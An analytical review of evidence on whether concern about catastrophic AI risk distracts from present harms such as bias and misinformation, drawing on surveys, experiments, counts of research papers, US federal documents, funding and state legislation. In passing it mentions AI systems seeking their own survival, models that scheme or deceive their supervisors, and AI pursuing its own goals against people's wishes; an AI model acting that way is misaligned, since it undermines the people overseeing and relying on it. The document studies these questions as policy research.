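Researchers' answers also depend heavily on the question. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. Seventy-seven percent agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43 percent agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". Since these figures add up to 120 percent, at least 20 percent agreed with both.

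These two results are consistent, because a researcher can think that newspapers exaggerate a danger and that engineers should still work on it. But a campaigner could quote the support for that work as proof that experts are alarmed, and an opponent could quote the view that newspapers exaggerate as proof that experts aren't.

Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on whether the risks are overstated, and people in industry averaged 3.57, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The sample included only about ten safety researchers (about 9 percent), and only 10 percent of the people Field contacted replied. Among all respondents, 63 percent had little or no knowledge of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as their own survival. The least worried people knew least about such ideas. Learning about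 the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to study them.

The 2023 AI Impacts survey, still the largest to compare specific harms, asked researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, ranked first, with 86 percent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The share was 79 percent for large-scale manipulation of public opinion, 73 percent for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, 73 percent for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 71 percent for worsening economic inequality. As in the Delphi study, researchers rated some social harms as high as weapons or higher.

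*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This does not show how they rank the harms, because someone could support a slowdown to prevent a pandemic, to protect jobs, or to give regulators time to deal with bias.

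## Whether attention to one kind of harm comes at the cost of the other

In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of AI destroying humanity suited technology companies and made it harder to regulate the harm AI was already doing. Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a similar case that year in *Scientific American* and also objected that too much AI research comes from companies or industry-funded academics. Joy Buolamwini warned that money and legislators' attention would go to hypothetical harms instead of existing ones.

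Researchers use the term "distraction hypothesis" for the claim that attention to catastrophic AI risk reduces attention to the harms AI causes now. This is a claim about cause and effect, so its truth doesn't depend on whether the catastrophic risks are real.

Attention to extinction risk could affect the public, researchers and governments differently. People might worry less about bias after reading about extinction, researchers might leave fairness for work on rogue AI, and governments might shift money, staff and parliamentary time. The usual argument that attention and money are finite proves little about whether any of this happens, because an hour a minister spends on extinction could as easily replace an hour on farming as an hour on bias.

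### What people thought after reading about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk draw individuals' attention away from the harms AI already causes. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British.

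One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, but ChatGPT rewrote them in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ.

Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. As expected, the headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms.

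| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's ability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's ability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
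| Impact if they happen | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses. At the usual threshold of 0.05, three or four of 69 tests would seem to show an effect by chance.

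Six of the seven changes are increases, although only one of these is clearly larger than chance would explain. The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which is consistent with the distraction hypothesis. The fall narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), which is not enough reason to dismiss it, but it did not reappear in the third study, which was larger and used the same question. The third study's published figures imply that a drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely, so if reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms, the effect is small.

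The experiment measured people's opinions right after they had read a few headlines, which is very different from following the news for years. It also let them rate each harm separately, so they could worry more about extinction without worrying less about anything else. The headlines were about existential risk, and nobody seems to have tested whether news of a cyberattack on a water system makes people care less about biased hiring.

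In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present ones. Arvind Narayanan went further in remarks quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post on the study, saying that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument" and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought that distraction had occurred neither in individuals' opinions nor in the work of the coalitions that lobby governments. He also thought that campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts since 2023, despite being unwilling to work together.

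The experiment cannot show whether he is right about the coalitions, because voters can go on worrying about bias while a minister moves the staff who worked on it to another project. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise treats the experiment as evidence against distraction in individuals but says questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain open. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

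### Did safety papers replace ethics papers?

Silva and Serena Oduro analysed 69,290 research papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning or language technology, and three cover ethics and society.

Language models sorted the papers in two stages, using only titles and abstracts. In the first, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek classed each paper as ethics, safety, reliability, or everything else. It put doubtful papers in ethics or safety so that the second stage could remove them. In that stage, a newer version of the model read the remaining 8,374 papers with longer instructions and kept those with ethics or safety as a main goal. This left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

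| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |

Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025, but by then the number of ethics papers had almost quadrupled and their share had also risen. Over the whole period, ordinary machine learning lost share instead, falling from about 95 to 88 percent. The results most consistent with safety displacing ethics come from the seven technical conferences, where the share of ethics papers had fallen to 4.2 percent by 2025 while that of safety papers had reached 6.4 percent.

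Even a rise in ethics' share of papers doesn't rule out displacement. Suppose that 400 of the safety papers in 2025 came from people who would otherwise have written about ethics. Without the growth in safety research, ethics would have had 1,613 papers, or 8 percent of the total. The counts would not reveal this, because the table includes only papers that were actually written. Detecting displacement would require following individual researchers over time, or comparing universities that received new money for safety with similar ones that didn't.

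Silva and Oduro also recorded whether each abstract mentioned harm that AI causes to people or social groups. About 11 percent of safety papers did, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Part of this gap follows from the definitions. The instructions classified most work on social bias in language models as ethics, and a reference to catastrophic risk alone did not count as harm to people. A safety paper about preventing an engineered pandemic could therefore count as mentioning no harm. But the share of safety papers that mentioned harm stayed near 11 percent while the field grew more than thirtyfold, so the growth did little to shift safety research toward social harm.

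Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers mainly concerned the catastrophic dangers that dominate public debate: 14 on models that scheme or deceive, 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities, two on controlling untrustworthy models and one on biological risk. Almost three quarters of the safety papers were about working out what happens inside a model, training it to behave as intended, or attacking it to find weaknesses in its safeguards. Many of these researchers may have catastrophe in mind, and companies and government institutes publish much of their work on dangerous capabilities outside conferences. Still, the conference papers offer little evidence that research on mass deaths has pushed out research on discrimination.

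To check the language model's labels, Silva and Oduro had a second model, from Google, repeat the labeling on samples. The two models agreed on 98 percent of papers in the first stage, but only moderately in the second, after correcting for chance agreement. One of the researchers then examined 131 disagreements and sided with the original model in 73 percent of them.

The definition of safety matters more than these errors. Silva and Oduro looked up papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety and found that their own model had classed only 27 percent of them that way. It had placed most of the rest under reliability or general machine learning. Under Roytburg and Miller's broader definition, almost as many papers from 2020 to 2025 were purely about safety (2,874) as purely about ethics (2,959).

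### Two fields with few links

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stay within one field, either safety or ethics. This might seem to count against the claim that attention to one kind of harm distracts from the other, since people who rarely work together are perhaps not taking each other's staff. To check that the separation was real, they compared their co-author network with versions in which they had shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. They could connect 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher through five or fewer co-author links, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were shuffled.

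They also warn that the links between the fields depend on very few people, because the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. But most of this dependence comes from the structure of the co-author network, since the same 1 percent still lie on 52.9 percent of the paths when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled.

The network cannot show whether anybody left ethics for safety, because it combines six years of papers. Sorting each author's papers by date would be a simple way to find out. The network also doesn't cover funding, and two groups that never write together can still apply to the same funders.

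There is better evidence that companies' work on bias declined. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Company research on safety and reliability increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release, while attention to bias declined. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes uses and risks, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6 percent of the universities' papers.

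Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts existential risk first, but counting papers cannot distinguish their effects. Profit alone could explain the pattern, because alignment training makes a model more useful to customers and published evidence of bias may be used in a lawsuit. Their count also leaves out the reports that accompany new models, where Anthropic and OpenAI publish some of their bias tests, so the companies may still be working on bias even if they have stopped writing academic papers about it.

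### Money, staff and legislative time

There is little evidence on this question for governments. A good test would compare spending, staff and hours of debate on each kind of harm before and after 2023, when the risk of human extinction from AI became a political subject. No such comparison seems to exist for any country.

The closest evidence on this question is a count in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). A language model checked 684 U.S. federal bills, laws, orders and other texts about AI for 24 risks. The table shows seven of these risks. A document counts as detailed if it sets out clear measures against the risk, usually in a paragraph or more.

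| Risk | Documents mentioning it | Share of all documents | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 130 | 19% | 50 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 7 |

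Privacy appears more often than weapons, and discrimination somewhat less often. The scenario that critics usually call a distraction, an AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes, is among the topics that appear least often. Concern about extinction does not seem to have crowded out everything else in Washington, at least up to January 2026, when the collection ends.

This is weak evidence, however. Hung and colleagues give no figures by year, so readers can't tell whether attention to discrimination was declining. A bill that died in committee counts as much as a statute, and one document can appear in several rows. The collection also leaves out general laws, which contain most of the rules against discrimination.

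Budgets are also incomplete evidence of a trade-off. In 2023 the British government gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI institute. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces British discrimination law, had a budget of about £17 million a year. The amounts show a large difference in priorities, but the commission's budget had hardly changed since 2016, so worries about AI causing extinction cannot have caused the freeze.

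Charities that fund work on social harm kept funding it after extinction reached the headlines. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in its 2021 grant. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms and public benefits. But foundations plan their grants months ahead, so they may have made these decisions before the attention to extinction could affect them.

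*The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) compares grants for research on reducing bias with grants for research on whether robots might deserve rights. For most of the period, bias research received more grants per paper, and policy documents drew on it more. The funding gap narrowed in the final year because grants for bias research had fallen from their peak. Robot rights are very different from catastrophic risks such as engineered pandemics, so the comparison provides little evidence about those risks, but it shows that a speculative subject can be widely discussed without receiving comparable funding.

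Governments have sometimes given catastrophic risk more attention than social harms. At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, three of the four sessions on risks concerned catastrophic dangers, and one concerned democracy, rights and fairness. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute dropped bias from its remit as it turned towards security. It is less clear that fear of catastrophe prompted this change, because ministers also wanted economic growth.

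### Opposition to regulation as another explanation

Bias rules may have lost ground because businesses and politicians opposed them, regardless of what legislators were doing about catastrophic risk. Colorado's repeal of its bias law fits this explanation well, because it followed complaints from businesses and the state has no frontier-model law that could have replaced it.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The provision would have blocked rules on both discrimination and catastrophic risk, and the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. The provision's supporters wanted fewer state laws of either kind. This suggests that attention to catastrophic risk is not the main obstacle to rules on discrimination, since supporters focused on that risk should have wanted to protect the state laws that address it.

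California acted on both catastrophic risk and bias in 2025. Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the law on catastrophic risk, in September. About two weeks later he vetoed SB 7, a broad bill that would have restricted how employers use automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers, because he thought it burdened businesses that used harmless tools. But that October, new rules from the state's civil rights regulator took effect that forbid employers to use automated systems that discriminate.

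Opposition to regulation alone cannot explain why laws on catastrophic risk passed while some bias rules failed. But frontier AI laws affect only a few companies, and American conservatives objected to disparate-impact rules long before politicians worried about superintelligence. Together, these reasons explain the American record better than the idea that concern about catastrophic risk distracted from bias.

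A narrow law on catastrophic risk could still distract politicians from social harms. A politician who voted for it can tell voters that AI has been dealt with, and so feel less pressure to act on its use in hiring or welfare. This would be hard to detect because the politician would never have to vote against a bias rule, but interviews with legislators and their staff might reveal it.

Some people who worry about extinction make the opposite accusation. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that campaigns about bias have made the word "safety" so unwelcome to the Trump administration that officials are reluctant to hear about existential risk. But the US AI Safety Institute kept its work on cyberattacks and weapons after "safety" was dropped from its name, so any damage to research on physical harm was limited. Hoes and Gilardi's survey experiments do not settle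 this either, because the regressions they report cover only the headlines about extinction.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the argument as critics usually make it in the press. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, so he is hardly neutral. Their version has two premises and a conclusion:

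1. Discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype and investment.
   - Technology executives dominate the debate on AI policy while calling for self-regulation.
   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
   - Political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on possible future AI.
2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.
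3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

The evidence for the first effect is poor. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. More investment could also pay for work on both kinds of harm.

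Executives are prominent, as the second effect requires. Swoboda and colleagues reply that many academics signed the same warnings, and that tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their industries, usually by playing down risks. This suggests executives' influence comes from their money and position. The claim about self-regulation has also become less accurate, since Anthropic has drafted a federal bill, though critics consider the bill weak.

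Swoboda and colleagues are less convincing on the third effect. They point out that Google's chief executive called biased images from Gemini "unacceptable" and suspended the feature. But one embarrassing episode is weak evidence of what companies choose to emphasise, and most companies' safety frameworks contain triggers for weapons and cyberattacks but none for discrimination. So the effect exists in the companies' formal commitments, though talk of extinction may not have caused it. Developers, unlike employers, also have the technical knowledge to test for weapons risks, which could explain the emphasis.

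Their answer to the fourth is now out of date. In January 2025, they noted that Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and signed laws on deepfakes, and that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. President Trump revoked that order the same month, and three states have since passed laws on catastrophic risk. Legislators now concentrate on catastrophe when they write rules for frontier models. But they are partly responding to abilities that models already have, such as finding weaknesses in software, so "possible future AI" no longer describes their subject very well.

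The first premise, as Swoboda and colleagues state it, requires all four effects, so it fails if any one is missing. A critic could repair the argument by relying on the fourth effect alone. The argument would then depend on the second premise, that laws about catastrophe reduce action on present harms.

The claim that attention to one kind of harm takes attention from the other is the weakest step in the argument, because work on one can also help with the other. Biden's order dealt with both, and audits or legally protected whistleblowers can uncover either. Swoboda and colleagues still accept that there may be some distraction. They give the example of removing biased and toxic text from a model's training data, which may be a high priority for someone worried about discrimination but nearly useless to someone worried about extinction. A team with time for only one project would have to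 choose between that and, say, testing whether the model deceives its supervisors. Such trade-offs are real, but they show only that one project can displace another within a team, not that public discussion of extinction has displaced action on discrimination.
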